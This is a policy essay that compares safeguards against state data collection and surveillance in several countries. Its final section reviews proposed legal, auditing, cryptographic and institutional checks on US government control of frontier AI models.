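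Jamaica's parliament passed a law in November 2017 that would have required people to register for a national identity system and give biometric data. The opposition was absent from the vote, and the Inter-American Development Bank approved a US$68 million loan for the system within weeks, according to The Gleaner (2019). The opposition party's general secretary, Julian Robinson, sued, though he said he supported a national identity system. In April 2019 three judges struck down the whole Act because several provisions violated the constitution and the rest could not stand without them, as Jamaicans for Justice's *NIDS struck down!* (2019) reports. Two of the judges quoted at length from Justice Chandrachud's dissent in India's Aadhaar case, according to Biometric Update's *Jamaica’s constitutional court strikes down national biometric system*. In 2021 Jamaica passed a new law that made enrolment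 voluntary.

Kenya's courts have ruled against the government more often, but their rulings have changed less. In 2019 officials registered more than 30 million people for Huduma Namba, a single identity number backed by biometrics. In January 2020 the High Court barred the collection of DNA and location coordinates and told the government to create proper data protection rules before going further. The government issued regulations and began distributing cards that November. In October 2021 Justice Jairus Ngaah ruled the distribution unlawful because nobody had carried out the data protection impact assessment that a 2019 law required. The Court of Appeal refused the government's request to continue without one, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*.

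A new president then replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba, which again combined a card, a permanent personal number and a national population register. The High Court halted it in December 2023 for the same failing, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. The judge lifted his order within three months after learning that a similar case was pending in another division, The Standard reports. Business Daily's *Court frees State to roll out Maisha Namba* describes the government as free to proceed. The organisation that brought the case maintains that the High Court has twice ruled that the law requires an assessment, according to Mwananchi's *Government now free to roll out Maisha Namba*.

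Timing explains much of the difference. The German and Jamaican judges ruled before the state had the data, whereas Kenya had already registered most of its adults before the first judgment. The Kenyan orders also rested mainly on procedure. The government writes the impact assessment for its own project, so a ministry that wants the system can write one and carry on. But the rulings on DNA and location data limited what data the state could hold, and they are probably the most valuable part of the Kenyan litigation.

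### How Britain destroyed its identity register

Britain's Identity Cards Act of 2006 created an identity card backed by a National Identity Register that would have recorded where and when people used their cards. Both parties in the coalition that took office in May 2010 had campaigned against the scheme. Their Identity Documents Act cancelled the cards and gave officials two months to destroy the register. In February 2011 a Home Office minister put the last of its hard drives into an industrial shredder.

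An earlier British scheme shows why the register mattered more than the card. The government introduced identity cards in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing, and by 1950 officials were using the system for 39 purposes. The government abolished the cards in 1952, but people who threw theirs away still had entries in the register, which it kept for a benign purpose, as the central register of the National Health Service.

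The 2010 repeal held for about 15 years, until the government announced a compulsory digital identity for workers, which it withdrew in January 2026. A law can't stop a later parliament from starting again, but because the old register had been destroyed, ministers in 2025 had to ask the public for a new scheme. The register was also easy to destroy, because only about 15,000 people had cards and no bank or hospital depended on them. An Indian government could not destroy Aadhaar so easily. Even in Britain, foreign residents kept their biometric permits and the passport database remained.

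### American telephone records

From 2001 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including which numbers called which, when, and for how long. The programme ran first on the president's authority and from 2006 under secret orders of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government requests for intelligence surveillance. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed it in June 2013.

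Analysts could start only from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, and in 2012 they used fewer than 300 such numbers. But they could follow the calls outwards for three steps. If each phone is in touch with k others, then h steps reach about

k + k² + … + kʰ

phones. With k = 100, three steps reach just over a million phones and two steps reach 10,100. President Obama cut the limit from three steps to two in January 2014.

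That month the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog inside the executive branch, reported that it could not identify any case in which the bulk records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent $8,500 to a Somali militant group. In May 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme.

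The statute the NSA relied on to collect phone records in bulk was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so the program could not continue unless Congress acted. The USA Freedom Act, signed on 2 June, ended bulk collection that November and left the records with the phone companies. With a court order, the NSA could still obtain the call records of a specific number and of the numbers in contact with it.

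| Year | Targets | Call records the NSA received |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million |

The 2018 figures come to about 39 million records per target. They overstate the number of people involved, because a long series of calls between two phones produces many records and two companies may report the same call. Even so, the programme was clearly still collecting a large number of records after the reform. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every record it had received under the new law, because companies had sent it some records it had no right to have and it could not separate those from the rest. It stopped using the programme in early 2019.

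In February 2020 the oversight board reported that the new programme had cost $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Most repeated what the FBI already knew, but two contained new information, and one of those led the FBI to open an investigation. The administration had asked Congress in 2019 to renew the power permanently, in case it became useful later. Congress let it expire in March 2020.

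This is the best American example of safeguards working together. A leak and a watchdog supplied the facts, a court removed the legal basis, and two expiry dates forced Congress to decide. The process took nearly seven years from Snowden's disclosure. The taxi driver's conviction stood even though another appeals court found in 2020 that the collection had been illegal.

Taking the records away from the NSA also did less than it could have, because the companies still had them. In 2023 Senator Ron Wyden revealed details of a White House-funded programme through which police had AT&T search trillions of domestic call records, often without a warrant. A shorter retention period at the companies would have limited every agency.

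### When a surveillance law expires

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies, without an individual court order for each target. The resulting database includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI agents can search it for those Americans. Congress gave the law an expiry date so that legislators would have to reconsider it every few years.

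Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expired on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, but little of the surveillance stopped. The surveillance court had renewed the programme in March 2026 for a year, and Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they run out. Companies must still obey directives issued under those orders and remain protected from lawsuits. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted this the day before, citing the court's renewal.

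Such a transition is reasonable because cutting off surveillance of a terrorist suspect at midnight after a failed vote would be reckless. But it delays the pressure that the expiry date puts on Congress. Supporters of the programme are trying to use the interval to renew it. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats on intelligence want a renewal before the members elected in November take their seats. The renewal would be part of the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), although the incoming Democratic majority would probably insist on reforms.

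Two Republican committee chairmen had already urged the administration, in a letter of 6 June quoted by the Congressional Research Service, to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. If a president could replace an expired statute with an order, the expiry date would restrain only presidents who chose to respect it. Surveillance inside the United States without a statute authorizing it would face a serious challenge in court, but only if someone could prove they were a target.

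### Three standing watchdogs

Courts and legislatures mostly act after something has gone wrong. A standing watchdog can look inside a programme every week, and its usefulness depends heavily on whether it can say no and who can dismiss it:

| | Can it block surveillance? | Who can remove its members? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Yes, by refusing to approve a warrant | Both houses of Parliament must agree, except in cases such as a criminal conviction | An annual report, from which the prime minister may cut secret matter |
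| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Yes | They are federal judges with life tenure, whom the chief justice assigns for up to seven years | Edited opinions, when the government releases them |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | No | The president, as things stand | Reports, with classified parts removed |

**The British commissioner.** Under a 2016 law, the Commissioner or another senior judge in his office must approve a warrant that a minister signs for an intelligence agency. The office then inspects what the agencies do with the results. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, admitted that it had stored intercepted material without proper controls on copying and deletion. The Commissioner called its handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". He told MI5 it would have to meet a stricter standard to get further warrants, a threat he could make because the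 warrants needed his approval.

He had also been approving warrants based on false assurances. A tribunal ruled in January 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully since 2014 and that senior staff had known of serious problems long before they reported them. It did not order MI5 to destroy the data. The prime minister also appoints the commissioners for three-year terms, so a commissioner who wants another has a reason to be accommodating.

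The US surveillance court normally hears only the government's side. It refused about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, though Judge Reggie Walton, who led the court in 2013, said the judges had required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications over one three-month period. In 2011 the court ruled that part of the NSA's internet collection violated the Constitution because it picked up tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The NSA gave up the most troublesome technique in 2017, after further breaches, and Congress banned it in 2024. The court has therefore stopped some surveillance practices, but usually slowly and usually after the agencies reported their own mistakes.

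Recent figures on FBI searches for Americans look much better than earlier ones. The FBI ran more than 57,000 searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, stresses the oversight board's finding that the FBI followed the latest rules 98.5% of the time. If that rate applied to all the 2025 searches, about 110 broke the rules. An earlier court opinion documented 278,000 improper searches.

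The figures cover only searches that the FBI recorded. According to the Brennan Center, Justice Department officials learned in August 2024 of a filtering tool that let agents search for Americans without making the record that the law required. The Volokh Conspiracy describes the tool as a dropdown menu for narrowing a query. The FBI stopped using it, but in March 2026 the court reportedly found another like it. The Brennan Center concludes that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. If agents ran as many unrecorded searches in 2025 as recorded ones, the compliance rate would fall from 98.5% to about 49%, because every unrecorded search breaks the rule on recording. Nobody outside the government can say whether the number of unrecorded searches was that large or tiny.

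The Cato Institute (2026) reports that the FBI merged its Office of Internal Auditing, which found the 278,000 improper searches, into a division that mainly investigates misconduct and shootings by agents. A court that relies on agencies to report their own errors will miss many of them if an agency stops looking.

The March 2026 ruling is still secret. The judge renewed the programme but objected to how agencies use filtering tools, according to sources quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The director of national intelligence missed the mid-September legal deadline for releasing the opinion, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. A year earlier, the director's office had published the 2025 opinion on 12 September (ODNI, 2025). EPIC sued for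 the new one on 24 November, when it was 72 days overdue, according to PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. Outside pressure can work. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered the Justice Department to give the Cato Institute records of past violations (Eddington, 2026). But that request had been pending for years, and Congress may vote on renewal within weeks.

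The oversight board that exposed the weakness of the phone-records programme in 2014 and 2020 now has one member. It should have five, and needs three to conduct oversight business. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats, leaving a single Republican, Beth Williams. Two of the Democrats sued, and in May Judge Walton ruled the dismissals illegal. He wrote that the president's view would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

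That victory lasted weeks, until the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the judge's order in July while it considered whether Congress had restricted the president's power to remove members at all. The statute gives them six-year terms but does not say that a president needs a reason to dismiss them. The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court, which ruled in June 2026. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* says the Court decided that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The privacy board's case was still undecided in November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to treat it differently.

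The board's staff kept working, and in April 2026 they published a report that praised Section 702 and warned that agents might be making too few searches for Americans. Senator Wyden told people not to fall for it. The board replied that it was following rules its full membership had adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. The programme may well be valuable, and a watchdog should be able to say so, but readers can no longer tell whether the board would have said anything else. This matters to European governments too. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, told Just Security that the EU's agreement to let companies send personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board's independent reporting.

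### The Privacy Act and the linking of federal databases

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974 partly to prevent federal agencies from merging their files into one national dossier. The act bars an agency from disclosing a person's record, even to another agency, without that person's written consent, but it has a dozen exceptions. One covers employees of the agency who need the record for their work. Another covers any "routine use" compatible with the reason for collecting the data, and the agency creates a routine use by publishing a notice. A 1988 amendment requires written agreements for some kinds of computer matching.

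The hardest test of these safeguards came in 2025. In March, President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with each other, to find fraud and waste. By then, staff of the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) were already seeking access to several agencies' systems, including Social Security records on nearly every American. The order's aim is respectable. The Government Accountability Office has estimated that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, and comparing databases is an obvious way to catch a benefit paid to a dead person.

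In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland blocked most of DOGE's access to the Social Security data, finding that it had not shown why it needed so much. The Supreme Court lifted that order in June while the case continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what it had told the judge, disclosing that in March 2025 DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved, and that one had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to look for evidence of voter fraud. The lawsuit exposed this misuse, but about ten months after it happened.

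The requirement to publish notices was little more effective. During 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected its system for checking immigrants' status to Social Security records, so that state officials could check the citizenship of voters in bulk. It published the formal notice at the end of October, months after the searches had begun.

For a time, the tax code proved a stronger safeguard than the Privacy Act. Since 1976 it has specified who may receive tax information and for what purposes. In August 2025 the tax service gave immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 people, and in November a federal judge blocked further transfers of that kind, relying mainly on the tax code. Another judge had earlier refused to stop the same arrangement, so the code was open to interpretation. But it gave the court definite rules to enforce, whereas an agency that relies on the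 Privacy Act's exceptions helps define those exceptions itself.

The Privacy Act's remedies are also weak. People can sue for damages if an agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully, but the Supreme Court decided in 2012 that only financial losses count. The Act has no clause that lets a court order an agency to stop sharing data, so the 2025 plaintiffs had to argue that the Administrative Procedure Act allowed them to seek such an order. The Privacy Act also covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't protect many of the people immigration officials were looking for.

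### Contact tracing in a pandemic

Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. It worked like this:

1. The health ministry's server gave each phone a series of temporary codes, which only the ministry could connect to a phone number.
2. Phones near each other exchanged codes by Bluetooth and stored them for 25 days.
3. A person who tested positive uploaded the stored codes.
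4. The ministry decoded them and called the contacts.

Singapore's ministers said data from TraceTogether, the country's Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under existing law, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. By then almost 80% of residents had joined the programme. After public anger, parliament passed a law in February that limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and rape.

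The law did narrow police access, and Singapore later shut the system down and deleted the data, except what police had kept for the murder case. But the original promise had failed. TraceTogether kept each user's list of encounters on that user's phone until they fell ill. This was a weak protection because police could require the user to upload the list, and the ministry held the key to it.

Apple and Google built a system in 2020 that removed that key. Each phone picks a new random number k every day and broadcasts codes

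c_j = F(k, j)

where j counts the ten-minute intervals of the day and F, like the hash function in a digital credential, works only one way. A person who tests positive uploads only their own recent values of k. Every other phone downloads these, recalculates the codes and checks whether it has heard any of them. The warning appears on the contact's phone, and no authority learns who met whom. A police officer who seized the server would find a list of random numbers.

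Germany used both kinds of technology. Its official warning app used the Apple and Google system. Many restaurants also used a private app called Luca, which stored guests' contact details in encrypted form for the health authorities. After a man died following a fall outside a Mainz restaurant in November 2021, police got the local health office to release Luca data on 21 possible witnesses, although the law forbade it. The prosecutors apologised. Police could not have obtained such data from the official app, because it had no list of guests to release.

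The private design prevented health officials from seeing how infections spread through contacts or checking that people stayed at home. It could still save lives. A 2021 study in *Nature* estimated that the app used in England and Wales prevented roughly 300,000 to 600,000 infections in about three months. Britain had first built a centralised app but gave it up, partly because iPhones limited how such apps could use Bluetooth. Two American companies thus decided what kind of contact tracing elected governments could run, and nothing obliged them to choose the design that gave the state the least information.

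### Estonia's record of who looked

The state has to keep some data, such as the records hospitals need to treat patients, but Estonia lets people see who has looked at theirs. Its agencies keep separate databases and exchange data through a system called X-Road, which signs and timestamps each request so that an agency cannot later deny having made it. Citizens can log in to a government website to see which bodies have queried their data in participating registers, and they can ask the reason for any entry they don't understand.

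The logs have led to fines from Estonia's data protection authority for police officers and health workers who looked up acquaintances, former partners or well-known people without a work-related reason. A police officer elsewhere might do the same for years unnoticed, because the victim would have no way to suspect it.

The log protects well against a nosy employee but much less well against a government policy. If the government decided to screen all taxpayers for some new purpose, the log would show an authorised query by an authorised agency. Investigators can also hide entries that would alert a suspect, and some registers are not in the service. A log also helps only with databases that people know about. In 2025 Estonian police suspended a network of number-plate cameras after the press reported on its scale and lawyers questioned whether it had a proper legal basis.

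### What officials must do to get round each safeguard

None of these safeguards is beyond a determined government's reach, but some take far more effort to defeat than others:

| Safeguard | What officials must do to get round it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A minister's promise | Change their minds | TraceTogether before February 2021 |
| A notice that the agency writes | Write another | The Privacy Act's routine uses |
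| A watchdog that can only advise | Dismiss its members or ignore it | The US oversight board |
| A judge who approves warrants | Win the judge over, or leave something out | The UK Commissioner, the US surveillance court |
| A constitutional ruling | Pass a law that satisfies the court, or start a new scheme and wait for a lawsuit | Germany, Jamaica, Kenya |
| An expiry date | Win a vote, or rely on existing orders until they can | Phone records, Section 702 |
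| Destruction of the data | Collect it all again | The UK identity register |
| A design that never collects it | Replace the technology on millions of phones | The Apple and Google system |

The promise, the notice and the advisory board depend almost entirely on the goodwill of the government they are meant to restrain. They may work well for decades under officials who accept their spirit, as the oversight board did when it had five members, but they fail under the kind of government that people most need protection from. Estonia's logs are somewhat better because a citizen can start a complaint without permission, but the state still decides which queries to show.

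Judicial oversight and expiry dates are a real improvement because they depend on people outside the executive. A president can't dismiss a federal judge or cast Congress's votes. But the executive can still easily weaken both safeguards by withholding facts, as MI5 did with the Commissioner. If Congress renews Section 702 this winter before the March ruling is made public, the expiry date will have forced a vote, but voters won't know what their representatives approved.

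Destroying data, or never collecting it, protects people without relying on officials' goodwill afterwards, because no emergency order can recover a shredded hard drive or a list of contacts that never existed. But somebody first has to choose to destroy the data or design a system that collects little, and governments seldom do so voluntarily. Britain destroyed its identity register after an opposition that had promised to do so came to power. During the pandemic, Apple and Google controlled the phones' operating systems and could require contact-tracing apps to work without a central list of contacts. Both interventions came early, when few people or services relied on the system.

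## Safeguards proposed for controls on AI

American controls on AI models are still new, as Britain's identity register was when the government destroyed it, and they could still take a different form. Most of the proposed safeguards borrow from older law or from cryptography, and each limits a different power:

| Proposal | Power it limits | Main cost | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute with criteria, deadlines, reasons and court review | Officials' freedom to hold back a model | Time to pass it and litigate over it | The EU, in part |
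| A tester separate from agencies that would use the model | Early use for hacking or surveillance | Less expertise in real attacks | Britain, in part |
| Independent auditors | The state's need to handle the model itself | Conflicts of interest, few qualified people | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Proofs about a training run | Inspectors' access to weights and data | Years of development | Nobody, for frontier models |
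| A board and auditors for a central AI project | The president's control of the project | Slower development | Nobody |
| Emergency orders that lapse | Suspension without a judge's approval | A dangerous model may return too soon | Wiretap law, but not AI law |

### A statute with deadlines

Congress could require officials to publish the criteria for restricting a model, decide by a fixed date, give written reasons and defend the decision in court. Mark and Scher think a compulsory approval system would need an act of Congress anyway. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency can't claim a power of great economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly granted it.

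The statute would have to specify whom it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering large developers instead of particular models, and identifying them by, for example, their annual spending on AI research. A company knows what it spends, so it can tell whether the law applies without asking an official. This rule would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. It also doesn't specify which models officials may block, so the statute would need to describe the dangerous abilities. Officials could publish that description and keep the test questions secret, which would make it harder for developers to train a model to hide what it can do.

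Companies and officials bargained over the deadline before Executive Order 14409 set it at 30 days. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. But a deadline does little if officials can ignore it. In drug regulation, a company may start human trials 30 days after applying unless the FDA orders a hold, which it must then explain in writing. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could release its model if officials missed the deadline. An agency with too few testers would then either let dangerous models through or block every model just before the deadline, so Congress would have to pay for enough staff.

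Mark and Scher also warn that agencies may write rules too slowly for AI, because they normally have to publish a draft and consider comments. Congress could write the deadlines and the right to a hearing into the statute, and let the agency update the technical tests more quickly.

### Free-speech safeguards for licensing

American courts have long experience with officials who must approve something before the public sees it. In the early 1960s Maryland required cinemas to submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors. A Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without doing so and was found guilty, although the state conceded that the film would have received a licence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) reversed the conviction. The Court accepted that a state may require advance submission, but only under these conditions:

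- The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo.
- The court must decide promptly.

The Court reasoned that because a censor's job is to censor, he may care less about free expression than a judge does. Maryland's record supported this, since its highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, but in one of them the film's distributor had waited six months for a final ruling. In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same conditions to live theatre, after officials in Chattanooga had refused to let a touring company stage the musical *Hair*.

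Suppose a statute banned the release of any frontier model until an agency had cleared it. Under *Freedman*, the agency would have to show that the model could, for example, break into hospital networks unaided. It would have to sue within perhaps 30 days or let the developer release the model. The June directive to Anthropic reversed that burden by leaving the company to persuade the department that had issued it. The main difficulty with applying *Freedman* is that a judge would have to assess classified technical evidence within days. Some federal judges already handle secret evidence, but they would need technical advisers who worked for neither side.

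Officials might try to avoid these conditions by making requests instead of giving orders. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of objectionable ones. Police then visited the distributors to ask what they had done about the listed books. The Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship. An AI developer that limited a release at the government's request could cite the case, if it were willing to sue and could show that the request carried a threat.

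### Whether a model counts as speech

Developers can insist on the *Freedman* safeguards only if releasing a model is speech, and no court has settled whether it is. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Mark and Scher agree about weights, but think the Constitution probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write, read and discuss.

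A related dispute is whether the First Amendment protects what models write. The law professor Alexander Tsesis, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026), considers it significant that machines lack the consciousness of human speakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot can express an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at its developer holds, so the opinion is hard to describe as one person's message to another. On the other side, Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, relies on Americans' right to receive ideas from any source and compares a developer's choices about training data and guardrails to an editor's decisions. Another Lawfare article says language models themselves have a clear claim to be "pure speech".

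Barthold's argument from listeners' rights is persuasive. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, and a reader can learn from a text even if its author was not conscious. But nobody reads a model's weights, so this argument supports access to the model's answers more than a right to publish its weights.

Even if a developer won on this point, it might not get *Freedman*'s protections. Mark and Scher explain that courts don't require them for content-neutral rules that regulate only when, where or how people speak. Officials would say that a limit on a model's hacking ability concerns what the model does, not which ideas it expresses. They would find that harder to say about a test based on a model's answers about how to make a pathogen.

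Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though the status of weights is unclear. Congress could add these protections by statute, which would spare developers years of litigation over what weights are. They would limit only the government's power to block a model and would not stop officials from using the model while they had it.

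### Testers who do not use what they test

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and part of MITRE, assess the models while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

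These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. However, several depend on the Defense Department, which wants to use the same models. The proposal would therefore remove a conflict of interest with companies but leave one with the state.

Under a stricter separation, the NSA would write the test questions, a civilian body such as the Commerce Department's testing centre would run the tests, and the NSA would receive only the scores. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry, though it also works with intelligence agencies. Civilian testers may miss a danger that an experienced hacker would notice, so the NSA could lend them staff for particular tests.

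Congress could also limit pre-release access to testing models and repairing the software flaws they find, and require officials to delete their copies afterwards. Deletion is nearly impossible to prove, because a copy of the weights fits on a few hard drives. Testers would also keep what they learned. If a model finds 50 unknown flaws during a test, an intelligence agency could exploit them after deleting its copy. Testers should therefore work on computers that the developer or a third party controls, and report any flaws they find to the software's makers. An interagency process, with the NSA as its secretariat, decides whether the government discloses a flaw or keeps it secret. If flaws found in safety tests were exempt from that process, the agencies would lose some intelligence, but developers would have a better reason to cooperate.

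Outside inspectors could check the logs of who used a model. To make tampering visible, the system can link each entry e_i to the previous ones by calculating

L_i = H(L_{i−1}, e_i)

where H is the kind of one-way function that digital credentials use. If the system sends the latest value to an inspector every night, nobody can later alter or delete an entry without producing values that disagree with the inspector's. An inspector general or a cleared congressional office could then look for queries that had nothing to do with testing. The log is useless if an agency runs its own copy of the model elsewhere, which is another reason not to hand over the weights.

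### Private auditors

Private auditors can check a developer without giving officials the model, but the developer usually pays them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that concealed huge debts. American law now restricts which other services an auditor may sell to a client, but the client still pays for the audit.

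Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly chose some factories for a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

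A state could charge AI developers a fee and assign auditors in the same way. It would need more qualified firms than exist today, since random assignment does little when there are only two to choose from. The agency could have civilian testers repeat a sample of each audit, which would make it harder for an auditor to decide the result alone to please a developer, or for an official to do so to please a minister. Auditors would also need strong security, because an unreleased model could be stolen from any auditor with access to it.

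### Proving a fact about a training run

An inspector may want to know how much computation a training run used, or whether it included forbidden data, without seeing the model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit described a way of checking. A simplified version works like this:

1. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training, and gives the inspector a hash of each saved copy and of the data used in between.
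2. After training, the inspector picks some intervals at random.
3. A sealed computer that both sides trust loads the weights from the start of each chosen interval and repeats that part of the training.
4. The computer tells the inspector only whether the results match.

If the developer has falsified a fraction f of the intervals and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one false interval is about

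1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of a training run's intervals are falsified, 60 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a run of 10,000 intervals, those checks would repeat only 0.6% of the training. Chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so the checks must allow small differences, which someone might exploit to cheat. The method also can't detect a training run on chips the inspector doesn't know about.

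A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed computer, but it is far too slow for frontier models. In 2024 one of the fastest systems took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters. Frontier models are thousands of times larger and train for many thousands of steps.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, and identity checks on customers are nearly ready. Proof-of-training and meters built into chips are among the least mature. The paper treats this gap mainly as a problem for treaties, which most need the mechanisms that are least ready. The gap also matters for domestic privacy, because a government in a hurry would use the methods available now, which reveal more about customers than proof-of-training would.

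### Seven features for a central project

If the US government took over the most advanced AI development, outside testing would matter less than the project's own rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what those rules should be, without endorsing such a project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks.) The paper proposes seven features, mainly to prevent accidents and loss of control:

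| Feature | How it would work | Effect on misuse by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | Staff report dangerous abilities, and can dissent anonymously through a representative | Could carry a warning about an illegal order |
| Pause rules | Any technician can stop a training run, and longer pauses need more senior approval | Little, once a model is finished |
| Board | Civilian experts approve large training runs and new internal uses | Can refuse an unsafe model, but not a harmful strategy |
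| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks compliance, and another estimates the danger | Could expose misuse, if auditors see how officials use the models |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks rivals and plans for emergencies, including a coup within the project | Prepares for a plot by insiders, but less for one led by the president |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with treaties | Could let other countries detect a broken promise |
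| Plan for automated research | The board limits how much authority AI systems receive | Keeps people involved who could refuse |

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, using prepared topics but following up freely on the answers. The paper does not report how many experts took part, how they were chosen or how many supported each feature, so the list is best read as one researcher's informed design rather than a consensus.

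The board is the strongest check, because Congress would give it binding authority. To resume after a pause, the technical team would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The president could order a halt alone. Stopping would therefore be easier than resuming, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following the rules would in effect delay AGI.

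The paper leaves the wider danger of concentrated power outside its scope. It limits the board as far as possible to technical safety so that the board itself does not become too powerful. A president could therefore use a model that the board had approved as safe to track political opponents, without asking the board again. A special inspector general with access to the logs might discover this but could not forbid it.

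The president might also dismiss the board. One of the paper's models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Senate must confirm its five members, and no more than three may belong to one party. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on independent agencies, such rules might not protect members from dismissal. When the privacy oversight board lost its quorum in 2025, the surveillance it oversaw continued. For AI, Congress could instead bar new training runs whenever the board lacked a quorum, so a president who dismissed all its members would also stop the project.

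### Dividing control

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would apply the principles of separated powers and federalism to AI, with people, governments, companies and AI systems checking one another. One concrete way to divide control is to require several digital keys before anyone can start a risky training run or unlock a restricted model. If n holders have keys, any k of them suffice, and each would independently approve an abusive request with probability p, the request succeeds with probability

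Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. Suppose a developer, a civilian agency, a court, a congressional office and an ally each hold a key, and each has a 20% chance of approving an abuse. Requiring all five makes abuse very unlikely, at 0.03%. But if each holder also has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request, unanimity would block 67% of those. Requiring any three of the five reduces both errors to about 6%. The benefit disappears if one person can put pressure on three of the holders.

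A government can divide its purchases of AI among several suppliers, as the June 2026 memorandum on national security already requires. This protects the public less if every supplier has to accept the same terms of use.

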